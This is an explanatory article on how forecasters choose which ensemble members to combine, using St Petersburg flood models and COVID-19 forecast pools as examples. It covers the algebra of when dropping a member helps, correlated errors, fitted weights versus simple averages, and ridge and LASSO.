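# Choosing which ensemble members to combine in a forecast

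## What it means to choose a subset of forecasts

An ensemble forecast combines several forecasts of the same quantity into one. The forecasts may come from different computer models, from repeated runs of one model with different settings, or from people. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces the idea back to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the true figure. A 1969 paper by Bates and Granger made the idea popular among forecasters, who now combine forecasts in retail, energy, economics and epidemiology. They have to decide which forecasts to include, and a smaller selection sometimes predicts better than the easiest choice, which is to use every forecast available.

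St Petersburg, for example, lies at the eastern end of the Gulf of Finland, where cyclones crossing the Baltic push seawater into the mouth of the river Neva. A flood there means a water level above 160 cm at a gauge near the city's mining university, and the city has had about 300 since it was founded in 1703. Since 2011 it has had a barrier with gates that can shut the sea out. Closing the gates stops shipping, and the Neva keeps flowing in behind them. According to *Distributed simulation of city inundation by coupled surface and subsurface porous flow* (2013), the river brings about 2,500 cubic metres of water a second, enough to raise the level behind the closed gates by 2.5 cm an hour. The operators therefore want to close the gates for as short a time as is safe, which requires good forecasts of the water level.

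*On Classification Issues within Ensemble-Based Simulation Tasks* (Kovalchuk, Krikunov and colleagues, 2015) uses 13 alternative models of the water level at that gauge. Twelve come from two software packages, BSM and BALT-P, which the team ran in various modes and with weather forecasts from several providers. The thirteenth, HIROMB, is an outside model. New forecasts arrive every six hours and reach between 60 and 192 hours ahead, depending on the weather data used. The forecaster therefore has 13 different curves for the next two and a half days and has to produce a single forecast from them.

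Each of the 13 is a member, and together they form the pool. A subset is the group of members the forecaster combines. The full ensemble combines the whole pool.

### How many subsets there are

A subset either includes or leaves out each member. With three members, A, B and C, that makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 subsets: none of them, A, B, C, A with B, A with C, B with C, and all three. A pool of N members has 2^N subsets. Each new member doubles the count, because it can be added to or left out of every existing subset.

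The 13 St Petersburg models have 8,192 possible subsets. Most are of middling size. There are only 78 pairs, but 1,716 subsets of six members and 1,716 of seven. At one second per subset, a computer would build and score them all in under two and a half hours.

Each model added to a pool doubles the number of subsets, so testing every one soon becomes impractical. In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied American forecasts of influenza and COVID-19. Four of their pools had between 7 and 11 models, and for these they built every possible ensemble, from 127 for the smallest pool to 2,047 for the largest. Their fifth pool had 23 influenza models, which gives 8,388,607 possible ensembles, excluding the subset with no members. At one per second, those would take 97 days to run. In their appendix, the team judged it computationally impractical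 to run them all.

The number of candidate forecasts is even larger if a forecaster has more than one way of combining the same members. Kovalchuk and colleagues point out that R ways of combining N members give up to R × 2^N combined forecasts, in addition to the N original forecasts. Two ways of combining 13 members would give up to 16,397 candidates.

A forecaster who trusts none of the models can choose the empty subset, which has no members. Kovalchuk and colleagues suggest forecasting the average of past observations in that case. Meteorologists call something very similar a climatological forecast. The American Meteorological Society's *Climatological forecast* entry defines it as a forecast based only on a region's climate statistics, without regard to current conditions, and notes that it is often used as a baseline. The guide *Forecast verification* lists climatology among the unskilled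 references against which forecasters measure skill, along with random chance and persistence, the assumption that nothing will change. Including the empty subset among the candidates therefore tests whether the models are worth using at all. Whether a climatological forecast counts as the empty subset or as a member is partly a matter of convention. Fox and colleagues, for example, count a seasonal baseline that uses only data from past seasons as one of the 23 members of their influenza pool.

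A subset with one member means relying on a single model, but the forecaster can still correct that model's output. If a model has run 5 cm too high all winter, subtracting 5 cm is an obvious improvement, and Kovalchuk and colleagues have this sort of statistical correction in mind for one-member subsets. The notation covers both picking the single best model and combining several. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) treats model selection as a combination rule that returns the forecast of the model that scored best on validation data, meaning past data held back for comparing models.

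### Averaging, weighting and leaving out

Once the forecaster has settled on a subset, its members still have to become one number. The simple average gives each of them the same weight. For k members with forecasts f1 to fk it is

combined forecast = (f1 + f2 + … + fk) / k.

The alternative is to estimate the weights from past forecasts and outcomes:

combined forecast = b0 + b1 f1 + b2 f2 + … + bk fk.

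The usual method is least-squares regression, which chooses b0 to bk to minimize the sum of the squared errors over the past data. The intercept b0 corrects a steady tendency to run high or low. Kovalchuk and colleagues used such a combination of the whole pool, with fitted weights and an intercept, as the reference for their flood forecasts.

In practice, fitted weights often produce less accurate forecasts than a simple average, even though they draw on the members' track records, which the average ignores. Wang and colleagues write that forecasters still have little guidance on this "forecast combination puzzle".

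Choosing members and weighting them are closely related, since giving a member a weight of zero excludes it. A simple average of four of the 13 St Petersburg models is a weighted combination of all 13, with weights of one quarter for four models and zero for the other nine. Choosing is cruder because it only determines whether each member is included, while weighting determines how much each one counts. Dropping a member also changes the weights of the others. In a simple average of 13, each member counts for 1/13, and after one is dropped, each of the rest counts for 1/12. With fitted weights, the forecaster has to run the regression again, and the remaining weights may change considerably, particularly if the dropped member closely resembled one that stayed.

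Many forecasters first choose a subset of models and then weight its members. *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement* (2026) chooses a subset of 13 from 17 models by dropping the four with the largest errors on validation data. It then weights the 13 in three ways: equally, in inverse proportion to each model's past percentage error, and by regression.

### Measuring error, and on which data

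A forecaster needs a measure of error to judge whether one subset is better than another. The error of a single forecast is the forecast minus the observed value, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, and root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error. Both are in the units of the data, here centimetres.

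Suppose the gauge reads 20, 50 and 15 cm on three days, and member A had forecast 23, 47 and 30 cm. The errors are +3, −3 and +15 cm, so the mean absolute error is (3 + 3 + 15) / 3 = 7 cm. The squared errors are 9, 9 and 225, which average 81, so the root mean square error is √81 = 9 cm. The root mean square error is larger because squaring gives extra weight to the 15 cm error.

A second member, B, had forecast 12, 58 and 7. A pool of two members has four subsets. In the table, the pair's forecast is the simple average of the two members' forecasts, and the historical average is 30 cm.

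| Subset | Errors on the three days (cm) | Mean absolute error (cm) | Root mean square error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (always 30 cm) | +10, −20, +15 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| A | +3, −3, +15 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| B | −8, +8, −8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| A and B | −2.5, +2.5, +3.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Subset A beats subset B on mean absolute error but loses on root mean square error, so the ranking of subsets can depend on the measure as well as on the members. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that neither measure is inherently better. Root mean square error is the right choice when errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and mean absolute error is right when they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and produces extreme values more often.

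The pair does far better than either member alone because A and B were on opposite sides of the observed level every day, so their errors partly cancelled. Wang and colleagues observe that this is desirable but rare, since forecasters tend to build members with similar methods and overlapping data.

For these three days the pair is the hindsight best, the subset with the lowest error on the same data used to judge it. The forecaster learns this only after the three days are over. Suppose the forecaster then adopts the pair, and over the next three days A is 2 cm too high each day and B is 10 cm too high. The pair is now off by 6 cm a day, while A alone would have been off by 2 cm.

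The first three days in this example are the training period, the past data the forecaster uses to make the choice. The next three are the test period, later data not used in the choice. The forecaster can judge how good the choice was only on the test period. The textbook section *3.4 Evaluating forecast accuracy* makes the same point about forecasting models generally, saying that their accuracy can be determined only on new data not used to fit them. For the influenza pool, Fox and colleagues used the four seasons from 2010/2011 to 2013/2014 for training and the following three for testing.

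A forecaster working in real time also lacks complete errors for the newest forecasts, since, as Kovalchuk and colleagues note, a forecast can be fully checked only after the whole period it covers has passed. With a new forecast every six hours, each reaching 60 hours ahead, the ten most recent forecasts from a St Petersburg model are still partly unverified. With a reach of 192 hours, the number is 32. The training period therefore has to end before the most recent forecasts, unless the forecaster is willing to judge members on the first few hours of each forecast.

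### Two reasons to choose

Kovalchuk and colleagues give two reasons why selecting from the 2^N ensembles, rather than using the full one, can improve a forecast. Ensembles with fewer members can perform better, especially with multicollinearity, and the quality of each source's forecasts can vary over time.

Multicollinearity means that the members' forecasts move so closely together that past data cannot separate their contributions. The St Petersburg pool seems likely to have this problem, since 12 of its 13 members come from two software packages. If two versions of the same model rise and fall together, a forecaster may be able to tell clearly from past data how much weight they should get in total, but hardly at all how to divide it between them. Being able to change the subset also lets a forecaster respond when a model's quality changes. A model that did well last month may do badly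 this month, for instance because the weather forecasts it relies on have become worse.

The paper states both reasons in one sentence and supports them with examples from the flood forecasts, where choosing helped on average but made some forecasts worse. The reasons are best treated as claims to test separately, because either could be true without the other. A smaller subset could be better even if nothing ever changed, in which case the forecaster would choose once and keep the result. The members' quality could also drift while the full ensemble remained the best choice throughout. Acting on both claims is difficult because if quality changes quickly, the forecaster should judge members only on recent errors, but a short record is a poor basis for telling thousands of subsets apart.

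However, Makridakis and Winkler (1983) found in *Averages of Forecasts* that as simple averages included more methods, they became more accurate and the choice of methods mattered less. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) reported similar results for European COVID-19 forecasts and found no particular advantage in picking the models with the best recent scores.

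These findings conflict less directly with the case for smaller subsets than they seem to, because the studies combined forecasts in different ways. Makridakis and Winkler studied simple averages, and Becker and colleagues mostly took the median of their members' forecasts. Kovalchuk and colleagues started from a regression that estimates a weight for every member. Multicollinearity makes weights hard to estimate, but a simple average has none to estimate. Whether a smaller subset helps may therefore depend on how the forecaster plans to combine its members.

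## Theory: when dropping a member improves a simple average

Whether dropping a member makes a simple average more accurate depends only on how large the members' errors are and how closely those errors rise and fall together. A forecaster who knows both can work out the answer for any member with a little algebra.

### The error of an average

The error of an average is the average of the errors. For k members with errors e1 to ek, the squared error on one occasion is therefore

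(e1 + e2 + … + ek)² / k².

Multiplying out the bracket gives the square of every error, plus twice the product of every pair of errors. Over many occasions,

mean squared error of the average = (sum of the members' mean squared errors + 2 × sum of the mean products of all pairs) / k².

Members A and B in the three-day flood example had mean squared errors of 81 and 64. The products of their errors on the three days are −24, −24 and −120, which average −56. The pair's mean squared error is therefore (81 + 64 − 2 × 56) / 4 = 8.25, and its square root is 2.9 cm. If the products had averaged zero, the root mean squared error would have been 6.0 cm.

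Members are unbiased if their errors average zero in the long run. A member's mean squared error is then the variance of its errors, and the mean product of two members' errors is their covariance. Dividing the covariance by the two members' standard deviations gives their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The same algebra holds for biased members, with mean squares and mean products in place of variances and covariances. A bias shared by all members remains in the simple average, whichever members the forecaster drops. If every St Petersburg model ran 5 cm high, the average would too.

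### The removal rule

Suppose a forecaster with N unbiased members is thinking of dropping one of them, the candidate. Three quantities matter:

- s, the error variance of the simple average of the other N − 1 members
- v, the candidate's own error variance
- c, the covariance between the candidate's errors and the errors of that average

The full ensemble is N − 1 parts the others' average and one part the candidate, so its error variance is

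((N − 1)² s + 2(N − 1)c + v) / N².

Without the candidate it is s. Dropping the candidate helps if s is the smaller of the two. Multiplying both sides by N² and collecting the terms in s, with N² − (N − 1)² = 2N − 1, gives the condition

v + 2(N − 1)c > (2N − 1)s.

Zhou, Wu and Tang (2002), in *Ensembling Neural Networks*, derived an equivalent rule for pools of neural networks when most methods combined every available network. Their rule uses the full ensemble's error in place of s. The two rules always agree, because the full ensemble's error equals s exactly when dropping the candidate makes no difference. Forecasters have since used the paper's subtitle, "Many Could Be Better Than All", as an argument for choosing subsets.

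In a first example, three members have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1, 1 and 4. The simple average of all three has an error variance of (1 + 1 + 4) / 9 = 0.667, while the average of the two good members has (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Under the rule, the forecaster should drop the poor member because its variance, v = 4, exceeds 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If its variance were 2, it would be worth keeping, even though it would still be the worst of the three.

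A member whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' can be a good deal less accurate than they are and still improve the average. If 12 members each have an error variance of 1 and all errors are uncorrelated, adding a thirteenth makes the average worse only if its variance exceeds 25/12, or about 2.08. Its typical error (the standard deviation) can therefore be up to 44% larger than theirs without making the average worse.

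The test is much stricter when members' errors are correlated. If the same 12 members have a correlation of 0.6 with one another and with the thirteenth, adding the thirteenth makes the average worse once its typical error is about 3% larger than theirs. The limit rises to about 20% if the thirteenth member's extra error is independent noise, which adds to v but not to c. In a pool of 13, the rule gives the covariance 24 times the weight of the variance, so the error a candidate shares with the others matters far more than its independent noise.

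The harm is usually small, however. If the thirteenth member has the same correlation of 0.6 and a typical error 10% larger than the others', including it raises the typical error of the average by about 0.6%. If its typical error is 50% larger, the increase is still under 4%. In a large, correlated pool, several members may well qualify for dropping under the rule, but dropping any one of them improves the average only slightly.

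The algebra is exact for the data used to calculate the variances and covariances. Applied to a training period, it identifies the members whose removal would have improved the average over that period. It is a guide to the test period only to the extent that the variances and covariances stay the same.

### When an accurate member does harm

Most people would drop the member with a variance of 4 without doing any algebra. The next example is less obvious because all the members are equally accurate. Members P and Q make identical forecasts, perhaps because they are two copies of one model, and R is independent of both. All three have an error variance of 1, so the covariance between the errors of P and Q is also 1.

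| Subset | Calculation | Error variance of the simple average |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 / 1 | 1.000 |
| Q | 1 / 1 | 1.000 |
| R | 1 / 1 | 1.000 |
| P and Q | (1 + 1 + 2) / 4 | 1.000 |
| P and R | (1 + 1) / 4 | 0.500 |
| Q and R | (1 + 1) / 4 | 0.500 |
| P, Q and R | (1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 9 | 0.556 |

Dropping either copy lowers the error variance from 0.556 to 0.5. In the rule, v = 1, c = 0.5 and s = 0.5, so the comparison is 3 against 2.5. Q is harmful because it gives P's forecast two-thirds of the weight. A forecaster who ranked members by their individual scores would find all three tied and have no reason to choose P and R over P and Q, even though averaging P and Q is no better than using a single member.

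Dropping Q can reduce the error even if P and Q are not exact copies. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the full ensemble's error variance is (3 + 2ρ) / 9, which exceeds the 0.5 obtained without Q when ρ is above 0.75. Below that, keeping Q lowers the error variance. Zhou and colleagues also use duplicates to illustrate their rule, but every network in their example is a copy of the same one, so dropping some does not change the error. Extra copies can increase the error only if the ensemble also includes at least one member that is not a copy.

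Another way of writing the error of a simple average shows how the two examples differ:

mean squared error of the average = average of the members' mean squared errors − (sum of the mean squared differences between all pairs of forecasts) / N².

The term after the minus sign measures diversity. It does not involve the observed values, so a forecaster can compute it before the outcome is known. With variances of 1, 1 and 4, the members' average error is 2 and the diversity term is 1.33, so the combined forecast has an error of 0.667. Dropping the poor member reduces diversity to 0.5 but reduces the average error by more, from 2 to 1, so the combined error falls to 0.5. In the duplicate example, dropping Q leaves the average error at 1 and raises diversity from 0.44 to 0.5.

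Wang, Kang and Li (2022), in *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, base a method of choosing members on this split. They write that existing methods mainly remove the worst performers. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020) offer one of the few methods that consider diversity, but it screens for low accuracy and for highly correlated errors separately. Wang, Kang and Li object that a poor forecaster whose forecasts differ from the others' may fail the accuracy screen and yet improve the average. The removal rule supports this objection because it weighs v and c together. Their experiments suggest, however, that the point matters less in practice than in theory, and they conclude that forecasters do not always need to consider diversity when they trim a pool.

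### Equally good, equally correlated members

Suppose instead that every member has the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation r. The sum in the formula then contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, counting each pair twice, and it simplifies to

error variance of the average = variance × (r + (1 − r)/N).

In this case, adding a member never increases the error variance of the average, because the part that depends on N shrinks as N grows and the rest stays the same. The table shows how quickly the benefit fades when each member has an error variance of 1.

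| Correlation r | 2 members | 4 members | 13 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

At a correlation of 0.6, going from one member to four removes 30% of the error variance, and adding nine more removes only another 7 percentage points. This fits Makridakis and Winkler's finding that averages improved as they included more methods. A forecaster with 13 similar members could therefore use four of them and lose little accuracy, which may matter if running each member takes substantial resources.

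Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed the same idea by converting a set of dependent sources into a smaller, equivalent number of independent ones. They found that the upper limits on that number tend to be "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give Clemen and Winkler's formula for sources that are equally accurate and equally correlated. N sources with correlation r are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent sources. At r = 0.6, four members are equivalent to 1.43 independent ones and 13 are equivalent to 1.59. However many members are added, the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/0.6, or 1.67.

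Correlations this high are common among experts. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. Other studies they cite found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The formula requires correlations between errors, so these numbers should be used in it with some caution. Two forecasters who are both nearly always right will agree closely even if their rare errors are unrelated.

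*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between the predictions of three AI language models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions. For people, it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models were equally accurate and unbiased, averaging their predictions would reduce the typical error by about 8%. Averaging the predictions of three equally accurate people with a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by about 32%.

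These results are also relevant to choosing whom to add to a group. According to Broomell and Budescu, Hogarth showed in 1978 that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding experts chosen only for their individual accuracy.

### Correlated errors among COVID-19 models

During the pandemic, dozens of research teams sent forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The combined forecast of deaths from April 2020 to November 2021 was only about 1% more accurate than the best single model. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, a paper first posted in 2025, blame correlated errors. (Nobody could have known beforehand which model would turn out best, so matching it was still useful.)

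They computed the correlation between the errors of each pair of models that forecast weekly cases between July 2020 and December 2022. The average was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three clusters of similar ones, the average correlation within clusters was 0.82. With four clusters it was 0.91, and many pairs were above 0.95. Correlations between clusters were much weaker, and some were negative. They conclude that the ensemble consisted of a few families of models rather than dozens of independent models. Some estimates are rough because different pairs overlapped in different periods.

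Dudley and Eisenberg's toy example is meant to show how much this correlation increases the ensemble's error. It uses relative error, here a model's mean absolute error divided by that of a persistence forecast, which repeats the latest observation. In the real ensemble of 28 models, the median model scored 0.87, the best 0.67 and the ensemble 0.66. Dudley and Eisenberg imagine 28 much weaker models, each scoring 0.95, with no bias and no correlation. They calculate that the average of these would score 0.95/28, or about 0.03, a 97% improvement on the persistence forecast.

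That figure is wrong. Averaging N independent forecasts divides the error variance by N, as the paper notes, but mean absolute error scales with the standard deviation, so it falls only by a factor of √N. An average of 28 independent forecasts would have a mean absolute error of about 0.95/√28 = 0.18, an improvement of 82%. This is far better than the real ensemble's 34%, so the argument still holds, though the gap is smaller than the paper states.

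The equal-correlation formula explains most of that gap. For 28 models that each score 0.87 and have a correlation of 0.60 with each other, it predicts an ensemble score of 0.87 × √(0.60 + 0.40/28), or 0.68, close to the actual 0.66. The close match is probably partly luck, since the correlations are for forecasts of cases, the scores are for forecasts of deaths, and the models were not equally good.

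High correlation alone is no reason to drop members, because when all members are equally accurate and equally correlated, each one still helps a little. Dropping members can help when they form families of unequal size. Suppose 13 equally accurate members, each with an error variance of 1, form families of nine, two and two, with a correlation of 0.82 within families and none between them. The simple average of all 13 has an error variance of 0.45, because the large family dominates it. Averaging one member from each family reduces the variance to 0.33. Averaging within each family first, and then averaging the three results, reduces it to 0.30. Dudley and Eisenberg recommend this last approach, which beats dropping members because it also averages out some of the noise within families. If the families were equal, say three of four members each, the simple average of all 12 would have an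 error variance of 0.29, and keeping only one member per family would raise it to 0.33.

The paper also suggests training models to avoid errors that correlate with the ensemble's. Taken literally, this would reward adding random noise to a model's forecasts, which lowers its correlation with the others but makes it worse. The removal rule avoids this problem because it uses covariance. Noise leaves c unchanged and increases v, which makes the model more likely to be worth dropping. Dudley and Eisenberg guard against the problem by requiring every model to beat a naive baseline.

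### Why the best weights never make a member harmful

All the examples of harmful members so far depend on equal weights. If the forecaster knows the true variances and covariances and can choose any weights that add up to 1, adding a member cannot increase the lowest achievable error, because the forecaster can give the new member a weight of zero.

Even a poor member often has a nonzero best weight. When errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are inversely proportional to the error variances. For variances of 1, 1 and 4, the best weights are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. With these weights, including the poor member lowers the combined error variance from 0.5 to 0.444, whereas including it in the simple average raised the error variance from 0.5 to 0.667. In the duplicate example, the best weights give one half to R and a combined one half to P and Q. Adding the duplicate Q then neither helps nor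 hurts, because the error variance is 0.5 either way.

Equal weights are best when the members have equal variances and equal correlations, as *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves for nonnegative weights. An extra member therefore never hurts the simple average in that case.

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues allow selecting to be compared with weighting. For each of ten regression tasks, with data generated from known functions, they trained 20 neural networks and used a search procedure to find good weights. They then kept only the networks with weights above 0.05, an equal share among 20, and took their simple average. They kept 3.71 networks on average. On seven of the ten tasks, this smaller group did significantly better on new data than bagging, which here meant a simple average of 20 networks trained on random resamples of the data.

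They also tried keeping all 20 networks and weighting them. Relative to a single network's error of 1, the weighted combination of 20 had an error of 0.336 and the simple average of the selected few had an error of 0.337. Leaving out most of the networks therefore worked about as well as weighting them all. The small group's advantage over the plain average of 20 seems to have come from not giving all 20 networks equal weight. Both methods had the advantage of 1,000 to 5,000 examples per task, far more than most forecasters have.

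Real forecasters have to estimate the weights, so an extra member can again make the forecast worse. In *Think Before You Forecast*, Liang, Hong and colleagues (2026) state that a larger pool improves the forecast exactly when it lowers the best achievable error by more than it raises the error from imperfect weights. They generated many variants of a trained model's forecast and combined them, in 432 configurations of data, model, forecast length and random seed. A simple average of the variants reduced squared error by 3.5% relative to the original model, and weights learned from earlier data reduced it by 6.4%.

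The textbook formula for the optimal weights requires inverting the matrix of variances and covariances. Zhou and colleagues report that this rarely works well in practice, because a pool usually contains some networks that are very similar, and the matrix then has no inverse or only an unstable one. In the duplicate example, the covariances don't determine how to divide the weight of one half between P and Q.

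## Theory: why fitted weights suffer when members are alike

When members are alike, weights estimated from past errors vary widely from one sample to the next. This variation does less harm than one might expect, at least while the members keep behaving as they did in the training period.

### The best weights for two members

In their 1969 paper, *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to decide the weights. Suppose two unbiased members have error standard deviations σ1 and σ2, and their errors have correlation r. If the weights add up to 1, the first member's best weight is

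w = (σ2² − rσ1σ2) / (σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2),

and the second member's is 1 − w. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. For two very similar members it is close to zero, and so is the numerator, which means that a small change in r can move w a long way.

The table shows this for two members with error standard deviations of 1 and 1.1. The last column gives the typical error in w when the forecaster estimates w from 40 past cases.

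| Correlation | First weight | Second weight | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, simple average | Typical error in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 1.375 | −0.375 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 3.78 | −2.78 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.79 |

The second weight turns negative once the correlation exceeds σ1/σ2, here 0.91. If the first member forecasts a water level of 100 cm and the second 110 cm, the weights for a correlation of 0.95 combine them into a forecast of about 96 cm, which is lower than both. This makes sense if the second member repeats the first one's mistakes in exaggerated form, because a higher second forecast then suggests that both are too high.

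In *Consolidation of Multimodel Forecasts by Ridge Regression*, a study of seasonal climate forecasts, Peña and van den Dool (2008) still reject negative weights. They doubt users would believe a forecast of cold that is based on a skilful model's prediction of warmth.

A forecaster also can't tell from a short record which row of the table applies. If the true correlation is 0.90, about 95% of samples of 40 cases will have a correlation between 0.82 and 0.95. The second member could therefore easily get a substantial positive or negative weight.

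### What it costs to estimate weights

Suppose a forecaster fits a regression with k members to T past cases. The residual variance is the error variance that would remain if the forecaster knew the best weights. On new cases, the expected squared error is

residual variance × (1 + k / (T − k − 1)).

The second term in the bracket is the error added by estimating the weights. The formula assumes that the forecasts and the remaining errors follow normal distributions, that the cases are independent, that the relations between members and outcomes stay the same, and that the regression has no intercept. Estimating an intercept adds about as much error as estimating one more weight.

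A pool of 13 members with a residual variance of 1.00 would forecast better than a subset of four with a residual variance of 1.10 if the weights were known. When the weights are fitted to 40 past cases, however, the full pool's expected squared error is 1.00 × (1 + 13/26) = 1.50, against 1.10 × (1 + 4/35) = 1.23 for the subset. With 400 cases, the errors are 1.03 and 1.11, so the full pool is better. The two errors are equal at 104 cases.

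By the same formula, if the regression already has k members, another is worth adding only if it lowers the residual variance by more than a fraction 1 / (T − k − 1). For a thirteenth member, that threshold is 3.7% with 40 cases and 0.26% with 400.

A real record of 40 forecasts often contains less information than 40 independent cases. Consecutive forecasts for St Petersburg, for example, cover mostly the same hours. Estimating the weights therefore probably adds more error than the formula gives.

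### Why similar members are poor value

The formula for the forecast error added by estimating the weights does not include the correlation between members. *Complete subset regressions* (Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann, 2013) reaches the same result for large samples, where the error added by least squares depends on the number of predictors and not on how they correlate.

An error in w affects the combined forecast only to the extent that the two members disagree. The extra squared error is the squared error in w times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. As the correlation between the members rises, the typical error in w grows from 0.14 to 0.79 in the table above, but the variance of the difference shrinks enough to offset the larger error. In every row, estimating w from 40 cases therefore adds about 2.6% to the error variance.

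Similar members are a poor choice for a different reason. Estimating a weight for a redundant member adds as much error as estimating one for a useful member, but the redundant member improves the forecast much less. With 12 equally accurate members whose errors are uncorrelated, adding a thirteenth of the same kind lowers the best achievable error variance by 7.7%, which more than offsets the roughly 4% added by estimating its weight from 40 cases. If all the members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the thirteenth lowers the variance by only 0.4%, and a forecaster who fits weights should leave it out.

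Multicollinearity does further harm if the relations between members change. Suppose a forecaster fits weights of 1.375 and −0.375 to two members whose errors have a correlation of 0.95. The correlation then falls to 0.50, perhaps because one model switches to another provider's weather data, but both members stay as accurate as before. The error variance of the weighted combination rises from 0.98 to 1.49, while that of the simple average falls from 1.08 to 0.83 because the members' errors cancel more often.

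Kovalchuk and colleagues' two reasons for choosing subsets, multicollinearity and changing quality, are therefore connected. Fitting weights to similar members wastes data when conditions are stable, and the large offsetting weights it can produce become dangerous mainly when conditions change.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Fitting weights introduces estimation error, which a simple average avoids. Fitted weights therefore beat the average only if equal weights are far enough from the best ones for the gain to outweigh that error, and often they are not. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes Bates and Granger's optimal weights as performing poorly in practice, more than fifty years after their paper.

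Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute this to errors in estimating the weights from limited data. Their evidence comes from simulations and a second look at an empirical study by Stock and Watson. They also support the common advice to ignore covariances and base the weights on error variances alone. In the two-member example, that gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45 whatever the correlation. *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016) adds that estimating the weights can bias the combined forecast even if every member is unbiased.

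This explanation also requires the possible gain from weighting to be small. In *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, Elliott (2011) calculated the maximum gain when members are equally accurate, no two have negatively correlated errors and no best weight is negative. Under these conditions, the error variance of the simple average exceeds that of the best weights by at most 11% for three members and 25% for four. The earlier example of two identical members and an independent one reaches the three-member limit, with an error variance of 0.556 for the simple average and 0.5 for the best weights.

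Most pools are well inside these limits. In Elliott's three-member worst case, two members have uncorrelated errors and get a weight of one half each, while the third gets zero. If the two useful members' errors instead have a correlation of 0.4, the possible gain falls below 5%. Estimating three weights that add up to 1 raises the error by about 2/T, so even then the forecaster would need more than 40 cases to come out ahead.

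In *Combining Forecasts*, a major revision of that paper, Elliott and Liao (2025) drew random correlation matrices that met the same conditions. In the vast majority of them, the possible gain was under 5%. For seven members, nearly all the gains were smaller than the error added by estimating the weights from 100 cases. With 200 cases, 90% of the gains were still smaller than that error.

Both versions test the idea on real GDP forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey about the American economy. Elliott took 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had at least 15 quarters in common, and estimated weights on the first two-thirds of each group's record. In the last third, the simple average beat the fitted weights in 64% of groups. The later paper required more than 40 shared quarters, which left 6,648 groups, and the average won in about half. That change is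 in the expected direction, since longer records should help fitted weights. But the two papers cover different years, and because the groups share many forecasters, they provide far fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

Elliott and Liao also prove a result that favours choosing a subset: under their conditions, the simple average does worst in pools where the best weights are equal for some members and zero for the rest. The excluded members in such pools are nearly copies of one another. Elliott and Liao consider these pools unlikely in practice, partly because forecasters might ignore near-identical forecasts anyway. The St Petersburg pool, with its many related models, may come closer to this case than a survey of economists.

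The bounds depend heavily on members being about equally accurate. Schulz, Setzer and Balla (2022), in *Linear Hybrid Shrinkage of Weights for Forecast Selection and Combination*, simulated 500 settings with 8 to 16 members, 30 to 70 training cases and error correlations from 0.4 to 0.9. The worst member's error variance was two to five times the best member's. Fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.772 on new data, compared with 1.317 for the simple average. The simulated relations never changed, which favours fitted weights, but the gap is too large to dismiss. A simple average is a strong competitor only if the pool never had poor forecasters or someone has already removed them.

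### Ridge regression and LASSO

A forecaster who wants weights but distrusts large ones can add a penalty to the regression. Ridge regression minimizes

sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of squared weights),

where a larger λ pulls the weights more strongly towards zero. LASSO, short for least absolute shrinkage and selection operator, penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute sizes instead. It sets some weights to exactly zero, so it chooses a subset and weights it in one step.

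Ridge and LASSO treat similar members differently. Suppose two identical members should together get a weight of 1. Ridge penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is 1 if one member gets all the weight and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 if they share it equally, so ridge splits it. LASSO's penalty is the same either way. If the members are nearly identical, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the other, and chance differences in the training data can determine which.

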